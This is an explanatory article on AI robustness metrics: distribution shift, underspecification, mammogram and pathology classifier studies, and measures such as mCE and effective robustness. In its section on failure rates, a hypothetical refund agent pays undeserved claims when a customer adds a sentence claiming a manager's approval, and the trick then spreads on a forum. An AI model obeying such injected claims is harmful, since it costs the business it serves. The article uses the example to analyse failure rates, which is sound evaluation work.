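# Robustness metrics and how well they predict AI failures in deployment

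## What robustness metrics measure

A robustness metric is a number that describes how an AI system behaves when its inputs or operating conditions differ from those of its standard test. The difference may be a new brand of camera, a reworded question, a software tool that stops responding, or a person trying to make the system fail. Developers, buyers and regulators want these metrics because they have to decide about deployment before they can observe the system in real use. They can predict little from a good score on the standard test about what will happen once conditions change.

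Two systems, one real and one invented, illustrate the problem. The real one is IAIA-BL, a classifier, which is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers at Duke University built it to judge from a mammogram whether a breast tumour is malignant. It first sorts the tumour's edge, called the margin, into one of three types, then uses these to estimate how likely cancer is. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested the model, without retraining it, on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that sells mammogram-reading software.

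The invented system is a customer-service agent for an online shop. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. This one reads a customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's returns policy and can pay out a refund. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites a failure by a simpler system in Moffatt v. Air Canada, where the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. An agent with access to payments can also send money to the wrong person.

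### Training data, test data and distribution shift

A developer builds a classifier by fitting it to examples that pair an input, X, with a known label, Y. For the tumour classifier, X is the image of a lesion and Y is the biopsy result. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) describe the usual routine in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. The developer fits the model on a training set, uses a validation set during training to check that the model is not merely memorising, and leaves a held-out test set alone until training is over. Reusing the test set in later rounds of development inflates the score, because the developer tends to keep whichever version happens to do well on it.

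Standard accuracy is a system's accuracy on the held-out test set. It is a reasonable predictor of accuracy in deployment as long as the deployment cases come from the same source as the test cases, but Castro and colleagues point out that in clinical deployment they often don't. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a system and the data it receives in deployment. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on data that differs from the training and held-out test data, whether it was collected elsewhere or altered on purpose.

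P(X, Y) is the probability of encountering a given input X together with a given label Y. It equals both P(X) × P(Y|X) and P(Y) × P(X|Y), where the bar means "given". The kinds of distribution shift differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays the same. Of the 78 test images at Duke, 63 came from GE machines and 15 from Hologic machines. All 103 Emory images came from Hologic machines, and Emory's patients were younger. Castro and colleagues classify a change of scanner separately, as "acquisition shift", because the same body then yields a different image. The refund agent's inputs change when customers start writing in slang or in Spanish. A model that has properly learned the relation between input and label should still work on a different group of patients,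 provided that its training data covered the range of cases at the new site. Castro and colleagues stress that there are no guarantees for variation that was missing from the training data.

In label shift, the label frequencies P(Y) change while P(X|Y) stays the same. Tumours become rarer or more common but look the same as before. Malignant cases made up 46% of the Duke test images, 26% of the Emory images and all but two of the 449 iCAD cases. For the shop, the share of requests that deserve a refund may jump after Christmas. A developer who knows the new frequencies, say from an epidemiological study, can reweight the model to allow for them. The table of shifts in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that a change in label frequencies also alters P(Y|X). Where cancer is rarer, the same suspicious shadow is less likely to be cancer. The classifier's probabilities can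 therefore be wrong even when what it learned about how cancer looks is still correct.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. If the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, the same message that warranted a refund last week may warrant a refusal this week. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine and would badly overestimate the risk afterwards. Whether this counts as concept shift depends on the model's inputs. If they include the patient's vaccination status, then the inputs have changed. If they don't, the relation has changed, because the same scan now indicates a different risk. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* states that no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in how labels depend on inputs, so there is no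 general remedy for concept shift.

The move from Duke to Emory probably involved all of these at once. One radiologist labelled every margin at Duke, while several labelled them at Emory during routine screening, and radiologists often disagree about margins. Moffett and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random case with the trait higher than a random case without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.63 for margins and from 0.84 to 0.74 for malignancy, which both hospitals determine by biopsy. Some of the drop for margins may therefore reflect disagreement among radiologists rather than classifier error.

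### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines these three words separately, though people often use them interchangeably. The definitions are in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023), which takes them from an international standard, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. The wording below is from version 1.0 of the framework. NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor for public comment.

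Accuracy is the "closeness of results of observations, computations, or estimates to the true values", or to values accepted as true. Robustness, which NIST also calls generalizability, is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions".

A system can have one of these properties without the others. A tumour classifier that is right 70% of the time at every hospital is robust but not very accurate. A refund agent that decides 99% of requests correctly is accurate, but it will make about 100 wrong decisions in a month with 10,000 requests, so it is far from reliable if the shop requires a month without a wrong payment. NIST adds to the basic definition of robustness that a system should also keep potential harm to people low in unexpected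 settings. An agent that passes a person any request it can't interpret does this, even though it hasn't maintained its level of performance.

The definitions are too loose to compute anything from, because they don't specify what performing "as required" means or which circumstances belong to the "variety". CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, raises both problems in a summary of work it funded at Stanford. Engineers address them by narrowing the terms. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as keeping performance within an acceptable tolerance under specified changes to the input. The changes may be deliberate, as when an attacker edits an image to fool the model, or unintentional, as with sensor noise, bad weather or the passing of time.

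Pan and colleagues require a claim of reliability to include a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence. They hold that average benchmark accuracy measures capability and cannot support such a claim by itself. The definition of failure matters most for agents, because an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. If the refund agent pays the correct sum but opens another customer's records to do so, it has failed. If it cannot establish the facts and passes the refund claim to staff, Pan and colleagues would count that as a success.

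### How far, how small and how often

Robustness metrics fall into three groups according to the question an assessor wants to settle.

- How far does performance fall? The simplest metric is standard accuracy minus shifted accuracy.
- How small a change causes failure? Here the assessor looks for the minimum perturbation, the smallest change to an input, by a stated measure of size, that makes the system err.
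- How often does failure occur? The metric is a rate, such as wrong refunds per thousand conversations, and it depends on what users send as well as on the system.

A system can look robust by one measure and fragile by another, and neither result determines how often it fails in deployment. Suppose the shop tests its agent on 1,000 ordinary requests and the agent handles 970 correctly. Staff then rewrite the same requests with slang and spelling mistakes, and it handles 960. Performance has fallen by one percentage point, which looks excellent. Suppose also that adding one sentence, saying that a manager has already approved the refund, makes the agent pay claims it would otherwise refuse. Measured by the smallest change that causes a failure, the agent is fragile. The shop's losses depend on how often customers use such a sentence. If one conversation in 20,000 contains an undeserved claim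 with that kind of sentence, and the shop has 10,000 conversations a day, it makes one wrong payment every two days. If somebody then posts the trick on a forum and one customer in a hundred tries it, the shop makes 100 wrong payments a day, even though the agent and both test results are unchanged.

The tumour classifier is a real but less clear-cut example. Moffett and colleagues set the threshold score for calling a lesion malignant so that the classifier would miss fewer than 20% of the cancers at Duke, and they kept that threshold everywhere. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

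| | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant cases | 36 of 78 (46%) | 27 of 103 (26%) | 447 of 449 (99.6%) |
| Correct calls | 54 of 78 (69%) | 37 of 103 (36%) | 398 of 449 (89%) |
| Cancers missed | 6 of 36 (17%) | 1 of 27 (4%) | 49 of 447 (11%) |
| False alarms among benign cases | 18 of 42 (43%) | 65 of 76 (86%) | 2 of 2 |

The classifier appears to fail at Emory if judged by accuracy alone. Its accuracy is 19 points higher on the iCAD data than at Duke, its home site, but changed label frequencies account for about 14 of those points. Nearly every iCAD case is a cancer, and the threshold is so low that the classifier calls most lesions malignant. It got both of the benign cases wrong. With its Duke error rates and iCAD's mix of cases, it would have scored about 83%. The rest of the gain comes from missing a smaller share of cancers.

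Label frequencies explain much less of the fall in accuracy at Emory. If the classifier had kept its Duke error rates on Emory's mix of cases, its accuracy would have been about 64%. The remaining drop, from 64% to 36%, came from false alarms, which became twice as likely for women without cancer. Women with cancer were less likely to be missed at Emory than at Duke, so whether the classifier failed more often there depends on which patients are counted.

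The AUC for malignancy fell only from 0.84 to 0.74, and the two hospitals' confidence intervals overlap, so the AUC may not have really declined. AUC depends on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. If scores drift upwards at a new hospital, their order can stay largely intact while far more benign lesions score above the threshold, so an assessor who had only the AUC would not have expected the false alarms.

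### From tested changes to untested ones

Nobody can test every scanner, phrasing or trick. Anyone who uses a robustness metric to forecast behaviour in deployment therefore assumes that how the system behaved under the tested changes is some evidence of how it will behave under untested ones.

Predicting how a system will handle untested changes from its results on tested ones requires assuming that both kinds of change affect it in much the same way. Castro and colleagues observe that without any assumptions about how new data will differ, performance on it can be arbitrarily poor, and learning from the training data is arguably pointless. Sometimes there is good reason to assume the effects will be similar. A classifier that has done well at five hospitals with Hologic machines will probably do well at a sixth with the same make of machine and similar patients. Those five results are much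 weaker evidence about a hospital with a different make of machine, and almost no evidence about a type of tumour that has not appeared at any of the six.

A model can do well on one measure of robustness and poorly on another. In the mammogram study, Moffett and colleagues checked whether the classifier relied on the right part of the image by measuring how much of its strongest activation fell inside the box that marked the lesion. The figure was 0.94 at Duke, 1.00 at Emory and 0.92 on the iCAD data, though looser boxes may have raised the Emory result. The classifier's margin AUC still dropped by about a third at Emory, and they conclude that attention to the relevant part of the image is not enough to secure robustness between sites. The Stanford team whose work CSET summarises found a similar pattern on a larger scale, where most changes to training improved one reliability metric and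 left the others roughly unchanged.

Models that score the same at one site can also score differently at another. Moffett and colleagues ran two other models on the same images. Both had an AUC of 0.88 for malignancy at Duke, but at Emory one scored 0.80 and the other 0.69. Emory had only 27 malignant images, so the gap could be partly due to chance. These two models differed in design, but even a single training procedure can produce many models that score alike on the standard test and behave differently elsewhere, which is called underspecification. An assessor then cannot use the standard test to choose which model to deploy, and needs a test that includes conditions under which the models differ.

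## Choosing the test conditions

Two models that have learned different rules will have nearly the same standard accuracy if the rules give the same answers on nearly all cases from the training source. The answers may start to differ when the source of the data changes, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen with an epidemic forecast that has only two unknowns. These are β, the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the case counts determine that difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per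 day and match the early counts. But the first forecast peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. In the paper's simulations, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

A neural network has millions of unknowns, often more than there are training examples, which leaves far more room for this kind of ambiguity. The ambiguity is a different problem from training data that favour the wrong rule. For the latter, D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped on the standard test, so any copy trained for accuracy would tend to use it. When training is underspecified, by contrast, a copy with sounder rules would score just as well, and chance determines whether the developer gets it.

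### Same training, different models

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in production-scale models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained each model several times on the same data, changing only an arbitrary detail, usually the random seed (the number that starts the random number generator used in training). After checking that the copies scored almost alike on the standard test, they ran stress tests, each designed to probe a kind of behaviour that matters in use. The copies diverged on these tests, which shows that the training had not determined that behaviour. A mismatch between the training data and the new conditions could have explained an equal loss in every copy.

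For vision, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and 30 of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on a much bigger collection of images. The standard test was ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The stress tests were ObjectNet, a set of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, and edited versions of the ImageNet photographs. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

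| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unedited | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the 50 ResNet copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on unedited ones. If the scores on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies were roughly ten points apart. Standard accuracy did not help identify the better copies, since its correlation with accuracy on the edited images was too weak to distinguish from zero.

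The ObjectNet row shows that underspecification doesn't explain every failure. All the ResNet copies did about equally badly there, so a different seed would have gained the developer almost nothing. The copies did make different mistakes, though. Two copies gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

The medical imaging results are less dramatic. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their final stage of training. Their AUC varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The new-camera set was small, with 287 photographs against 3,712, but its size alone was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.007). The evidence from a skin-condition model was weaker. Accuracy within each skin type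 differed between copies, but chance could explain this in three of the four types examined.

The language experiments used BERT, an early Google language model. The team trained it from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to each task, which gave 100 models per task. In one task, the models scored how similar two sentences are, and the scores of all 100 correlated well with people's, at 0.87 to 0.90. The stress test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". Across professions, the difference between the two similarity scores correlated with the real share of women in the job, at 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the model. A model could therefore do the task well without relying heavily on gender.

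The health-records model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The team trained 15 copies, using five random seeds for each of three network designs, on data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The timing of a blood test partly reflects ward routine rather than the patient's health, so for the stress test the team moved each record to a different time of day and removed blood tests that are not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Scores fell and varied more between copies. Two copies that differed only in their seed each reversed many decisions, but the reversals were mostly for different patients or at different times in one copy than in the other.

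D'Amour and colleagues point out that these experiments probably understate the problem because they varied little besides the seed. But underspecification is more severe in some cases than in others. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds of a language model on thousands of combinations of grammar test and training set-up. The median gap between the best and worst seed was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a tenth of the combinations had gaps of 0.16 or more.

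A developer might train many copies of a model and keep whichever does best on a stress test. That can work, but the top copy may have scored best by chance. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of images on which a proof rules out errors from any sufficiently small change to the image. For handwritten digits, copies that did well on one test set also did well on a second. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation between scores on the two sets was as low as 0.31. A developer who picks a copy this way should confirm the choice on fresh data.

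D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies to one trained model, not to the design or training method behind it. A buyer should therefore test the exact model it will run, and test again whenever the supplier retrains it.

### Describing the conditions and the failure

Developers should base their choice of stress tests on a description of where and how people will use the system, but they often don't. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined over 50 biomedical foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks, and found no robustness tests for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence of robustness, reported for 33.3%, was similar performance on several datasets, which is hard to interpret without knowing how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% were tested on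 data from an outside site.

Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a robustness specification for each task, listing the conditions in which the system must keep working. Their example for an assistant that drafts reports from MRI scans includes conversations of up to 15 turns, scanners from the four largest vendors, common image faults, misspelt instructions and requests unrelated to MRI. The FUTURE-AI guidelines, which *Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes* summarises, similarly ask developers to define the clinical settings and the sources of variation in the data. For the refund agent, the specification would cover the languages customers write in, the faults of the order system and some customers' motive to cheat.

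The assessor also has to define failure and estimate how much harm each kind does. The harm of a missed cancer relative to that of an unnecessary biopsy determines whether the mammogram classifier's many false alarms at Emory are acceptable. Xian and colleagues let the MRI assistant refuse an image of very poor quality, but the assessor needs to penalize refusals too, because an assistant that refused half of all images would be useless.

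Some failures don't show up as wrong answers on any particular case, and an assessor may need experts to identify them. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used records of 85,432 patients to study models that predict whether prostate cancer patients will survive ten years. Two of their models sometimes predicted better survival at a more advanced stage of cancer, with everything else about the patient unchanged, which is the opposite of what clinicians expect. The researchers surveyed clinicians about which way each factor should push the prediction, then built the answers into the training. The model performed as well as before, as one would expect if the original training had been underspecified. An assessor can test a model against such expectations, for example by raising the stage in a patient's record and checking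 that predicted survival doesn't rise.

### Natural, artificial and simulated tests

The assessor then lists the changes that could plausibly occur under the stated conditions and finds a way to test each one. The assessor can collect real data in which the change has already happened, edit existing test data, or simulate new cases.

A natural shift is a change found in unmodified real data, such as images from another hospital or last month's messages from customers. Natural data combine changes as they occur in practice, including some the assessor may not have noticed. But these data are expensive to collect and label, and a fall in accuracy may have several causes at once. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which presents ten datasets with natural shifts, describes an independent test set from a different hospital as the gold standard in medicine.

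In an artificial shift, the assessor edits existing test data, for example by blurring an image or adding typing errors to a message. The assessor can test the same case with and without the change, so the cause of any difference in the results is clear. The assessor can also increase the change in steps, and the old labels still apply as long as the edit doesn't alter the right answer. But the edits may not resemble anything that happens in practice. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* warns that robustness tests of medical language models can diverge from clinical reality. Xian and colleagues prefer adding realistic typing errors or distracting medical details to adding random characters. Even realistic edits are an uncertain guide, because models that withstand artificial shifts often do no better than other models on natural ones.

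Simulation means generating new cases, or a whole environment for the system to act in. It is useful for events that are too rare or too dangerous to collect, and the assessor can often set the right answer in advance. But a simulator may leave out what makes real cases difficult. *Semantic and Visual Crop-Guided Diffusion Models for Heterogeneous Tissue Synthesis in Histopathology* (2025) describes a generator of tissue images. A pathologist who sorted 40 real and generated images got only 18 right, yet the generated images tended to have more consistent staining and fewer flaws than real slides. A tumour classifier could pass a test made of such images and still fail on a badly stained slide.

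### A worked list for a tumour classifier

A classifier that finds tumours in tissue slides is a better example than the mammogram classifier, because researchers have studied in detail how slides differ between hospitals. A laboratory cuts the tissue into thin sections, stains them to make the cells stand out, and scans them. One *WILDS* dataset contains 50 slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier takes a small square patch of a slide and predicts whether its centre contains tumour.

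Suppose a developer has trained the classifier on slides from three hospitals and wants to sell it to others. The operating conditions are lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients, prepared with each hospital's own stains and scanned on its own machines, with a pathologist checking every patch the classifier flags. The most serious failure is to miss a patient's tumour altogether. False alarms take up the pathologist's time. At an error rate of 1%, a healthy slide with 10,000 patches produces 100 of them. The assessor should therefore count errors per patient and per slide, and not only per patch as Koh and colleagues do. Sending an unreadable slide back for rescanning is an acceptable result.

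*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocols as sources of difference between medical centres. In the sample images of *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), tissue from one Dutch hospital is markedly more purple than tissue from another. Koh and colleagues add that patients may be older or sicker at some hospitals, and that a cancer subtype may be rare in one place and common in another. A reasonable list of tests would cover these differences.

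| Change | Test | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| New hospital | Natural: labelled slides from at least two outside hospitals | All the differences occur together, as in use |
| Stain colour | Artificial: recolour existing slides in steps | Isolates the effect of colour |
| Scanner | Natural: scan the same slides on each machine | Real scanners, identical tissue |
| Blur and folded tissue | Artificial: add the fault to good slides | Allows control over severity |
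| Share of patches with tumour | Artificial: resample labelled patches | Needs no new data |
| Rare cancer subtype | Natural if enough cases exist, otherwise simulated | Simulation can reveal failures but can't establish safety |

The first row specifies two hospitals because testing at only one can mislead. Koh and colleagues trained the classifier ten times with different seeds. Its average accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the three training hospitals, 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at a fifth. An assessor who had tested only at the fourth would have expected a much smaller loss at the fifth. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two hospitals, because the researchers chose the fifth for its unusual-looking slides and stopped each training run when accuracy at the fourth was highest. Accuracy across seeds had a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the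 fifth hospital, but also 5.2 points at the training hospitals, so this is a less clear case of underspecification than the ImageNet experiment.

Koh and colleagues checked whether accuracy was low on the fifth hospital's slides because they were unfamiliar to the model or because they were harder to read. They moved one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused much of the loss. An assessor can use the same check whenever a natural test gives a poor result.

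Newer and much larger pathology models are still sensitive to differences between hospitals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) finds that all ten models it evaluates strongly encode which centre an image came from. When a classifier built on one of these models mistook one cancer type for another, the error was traceable to images of the wrong type from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later evaluation of 20 models, none of which was fully robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) shows that training on images of matching tissue from several scanners and stains can reduce this sensitivity. An assessor could use such images for the scanner row of the table.

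### Constructing a shift from existing data

An assessor who can't collect new data can sometimes create a demanding test by splitting an existing dataset differently. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) do this in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* for trajectory prediction, the part of a self-driving system that predicts where road users will go next. They prefer real recordings to simulated dangerous driving, because a poor prediction in a simulation may only mean that the simulated cars moved unrealistically.

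Their method needs two functions. The first describes each recorded scene by some property, and the second uses that property to decide which scenes to withhold from training. They applied it in three ways to about 45,000 scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless-car company:

- *BackgroundAgents* withholds the 15% of scenes with the most road users who are irrelevant to the car's decisions, then deletes those road users from the scenes. The right prediction for the car should stay the same.
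- *EgoSafeShift* withholds the 15% of scenes with the highest score for potential danger to the car.
- *Environments* withholds scenes whose road layout is unlike the rest. These turned out to be mostly simple, straight roads.

With a random split, average errors on withheld and familiar scenes were within about 1% of each other for most measures. On the dangerous scenes, the average distance between the true final position and the closest of six predictions rose by 11%, and the rate of predicted collisions rose by 26%.

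Navarro and colleagues compare each model with two references. *Quality* compares it with a naive model that uses only the car's own past movement, without a map or information about other road users. *Stability* compares it with the same model trained and tested on a random split. For each score, they divide the reference's error by the model's error, once for familiar scenes and once for withheld ones, and take the square root of the product of the two ratios. They then average the result over five measures of error. A score above 1 means the model did better than the reference.

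The two reference points are needed because a model that already performs badly has little performance to lose. The naive model had the best average stability of the five models tested, although its predicted final positions on withheld scenes were off by 8 to 13 metres. Wayformer, which had the best quality, was off by 2 to 3 metres.

Even the stability score can hide worse performance on withheld scenes. When the dangerous scenes were withheld, Wayformer's collision rate was 5.2% on familiar scenes and 6.6% on withheld ones, yet its stability score was 1.03, slightly better than with a random split. Removing the dangerous scenes had made the familiar ones easier, and the gain there outweighed the loss on the withheld ones. An assessor should report the error on withheld scenes alongside the combined score. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per benchmark and attribute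 all the differences to the shift. The results of D'Amour and colleagues make that hard to accept for small differences, which another seed might have changed.

### Conditions nobody foresaw

Dividing a dataset differently can only withhold scenes that somebody has recorded, and Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their three shifts don't cover everything a car may encounter. Any list of test conditions is similarly incomplete, and good results on the listed conditions may not carry over to others. D'Amour and colleagues compared 100 BERT models on a dozen stress tests of language understanding and found that a model's result on one test was usually a poor predictor of its result on another, unless both tests targeted the same weakness.

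Running the system in its real setting, with staff ignoring its output, would expose some of the missing conditions. According to *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, developers of medical models usually don't assess them prospectively or in the actual clinical workflow. A trial in the real setting can reveal only the changes that happen while it runs. Someone testing a chest-scan classifier in summer 2019 could have listed every scanner on the market and run a six-month trial, and still had no reason to include COVID-19.

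## Measuring the loss of performance under changed conditions

An assessor can combine a system's accuracies on a standard test and a changed one into a measure of robustness in several ways, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* with two imaginary models. Model A's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the changed one, while model B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A.

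### Differences and ratios

The accuracy difference is the number of points a model loses under changed conditions. The accuracy ratio is its accuracy under those conditions divided by its standard accuracy. Model A keeps 94% of its accuracy and model B keeps 84%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) uses this ratio for image classifiers, dividing their average accuracy on five natural shifts by their accuracy on ImageNet. Ordinary models trained on ImageNet typically keep less than half of their accuracy. People who evaluate AI agents use similar ratios.

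Both numbers are easy to compute and explain, but they can make a weak model look good, as the stability score of Navarro and colleagues did. They also ignore what a model could score without doing the task. On a test with four options per question, guessing scores 25% on average, so a model that falls from 50% to 25% has lost its entire advantage over guessing, even though its ratio is 0.5.

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, correct for this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ask each question with the original image, with altered versions of it, and with no image at all. They then work out how much of the image's benefit the alteration removes:

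share of benefit lost = (accuracy with original image − accuracy with altered image) ÷ (accuracy with original image − accuracy with no image)

Measuring the loss as a share of the image's benefit to the model can change which result looks worse. Qwen3-VL-30B, an openly available model, scores 90.7% on MMBench, a test of mostly visual questions, and loses 29.4 points under the most harmful alteration. On MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning, it scores 40.7% and loses at most 14.5 points. The loss on MMMU-Pro is about half as large in points, but it removes 85% of the image's benefit, compared with 62% on MMBench.

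The share of benefit lost becomes unreliable when the benefit is small. Qwen3-VL-4B gains only 7.1 points from seeing MMMU-Pro's images, and its average share of benefit lost is −6.8%, which would mean that altering the images helped. But the average gain is only about half a point on 532 questions, which could easily be chance.

### Mean corruption error

A benchmark with many kinds of change needs a way to combine them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including blur, simulated fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Some kinds are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. They therefore divide each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If E(s,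 c) is the share of images a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model ÷ [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for AlexNet

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a model's error rate relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 kinds of corruption. AlexNet therefore scores 100%, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7%, so it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images.

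The mean corruption error (mCE) includes errors that a model would have made anyway. For the *relative* mCE, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each model's error rate on clean images from its error rates on corrupted images, which leaves only the errors that corruption adds. ResNet-50 makes far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), but its relative mCE is 105%, which means that corruption adds slightly more errors to its total than to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two designs. A model can also have a lower mCE than another without being more accurate on clean images. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%), yet has a lower mCE (73.4%) and a lower relative mCE (92.8%).

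The mCE predicts errors in use poorly because it gives every kind of corruption the same weight. A classifier of tissue slides, for example, may have to process blurred images every day but will never process images with snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions at their real-world frequencies. An assessor who has even rough estimates of those frequencies for a particular product should use them instead of equal weights.

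### Effective and relative robustness

Subtracting a model's error rate on clean data doesn't fully separate robustness from accuracy, because the size of the performance drop tends to vary with standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues instead compare each model's accuracy under changed conditions with that of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy.

1. Measure the standard and shifted accuracy of many standard models, meaning models trained only on the usual training set and without any technique for adding robustness.
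2. Rescale each accuracy x with the logit function, logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x)), which is the logarithm of the odds of being right. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 90% becomes 2.20. The rescaling stretches the ends of the range, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for much more than one from 50% to 51%.
3. Fit a straight line to the rescaled accuracies: logit(shifted) = w × logit(standard) + b. Taori and colleagues chose the logit scale because straight lines fitted best on it.
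4. Convert the line back to ordinary accuracies. This gives the baseline β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x.

Effective robustness is a model's shifted accuracy minus β(standard accuracy). It is zero for a model on the line and positive for one above it.

A technique can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test data. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the model's shifted accuracy with the technique minus its shifted accuracy without it. They want a useful technique to score above zero on both measures.

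For models A and B, suppose the fitted line has w = 1 and b = −0.693, which means the shift halves the odds of being right. A standard accuracy of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) then predicts a shifted accuracy of 66.7% (2 to 1), and 90% (9 to 1) predicts 81.8% (4.5 to 1). For the corruption errors, suppose the shifted test is a single corruption at one severity, and the reference model gets 40% of standard cases and 60% of shifted cases wrong. Relative robustness needs two versions of one model, so suppose a developer produced A by giving B extra robustness training.

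| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 90% | B |
| Shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% | B |
| Accuracy difference | 5 points | 14 points | A |
| Accuracy ratio | 0.94 | 0.84 | A |
| Corruption error | 25 ÷ 60 = 42% | 24 ÷ 60 = 40% | B |
| Relative corruption error | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | A |
| Effective robustness | 75 − 66.7 = +8.3 points | 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points | A |
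| Relative robustness of A | 75 − 76 = −1 point | (starting model) | B |

Effective robustness depends on which models are used to set the baseline. If the shift cut ordinary models' odds of being correct to a third instead of a half, the baseline for a model with 90% accuracy before the shift would be 75%, and B's effective robustness would be +1 instead of −5.8. A report of effective robustness should therefore name the baseline models.

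A model can even gain effective robustness by getting worse. Suppose an ordinary model scores 90% under standard conditions and 81.8% under changed conditions, exactly matching the baseline. Replacing half its answers with random guesses among 1,000 categories lowers these accuracies to about 45% and 41%. The baseline for a standard accuracy of 45% is 29%, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of +12 points, higher than model A's.

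### Expected accuracy in use

A buyer choosing between A and B needs to know how many cases in use will be shifted. If that share is p, then:

expected accuracy = (1 − p) × standard accuracy + p × shifted accuracy

With 20% of cases shifted, A's expected accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 75% = 79%, and B's is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 76% = 87.2%. Over 10,000 cases, A would make 2,100 errors and B 1,280. A is more robust by four of the metrics in the table, but it would be the worse model to deploy at any value of p, because B is more accurate on both tests.

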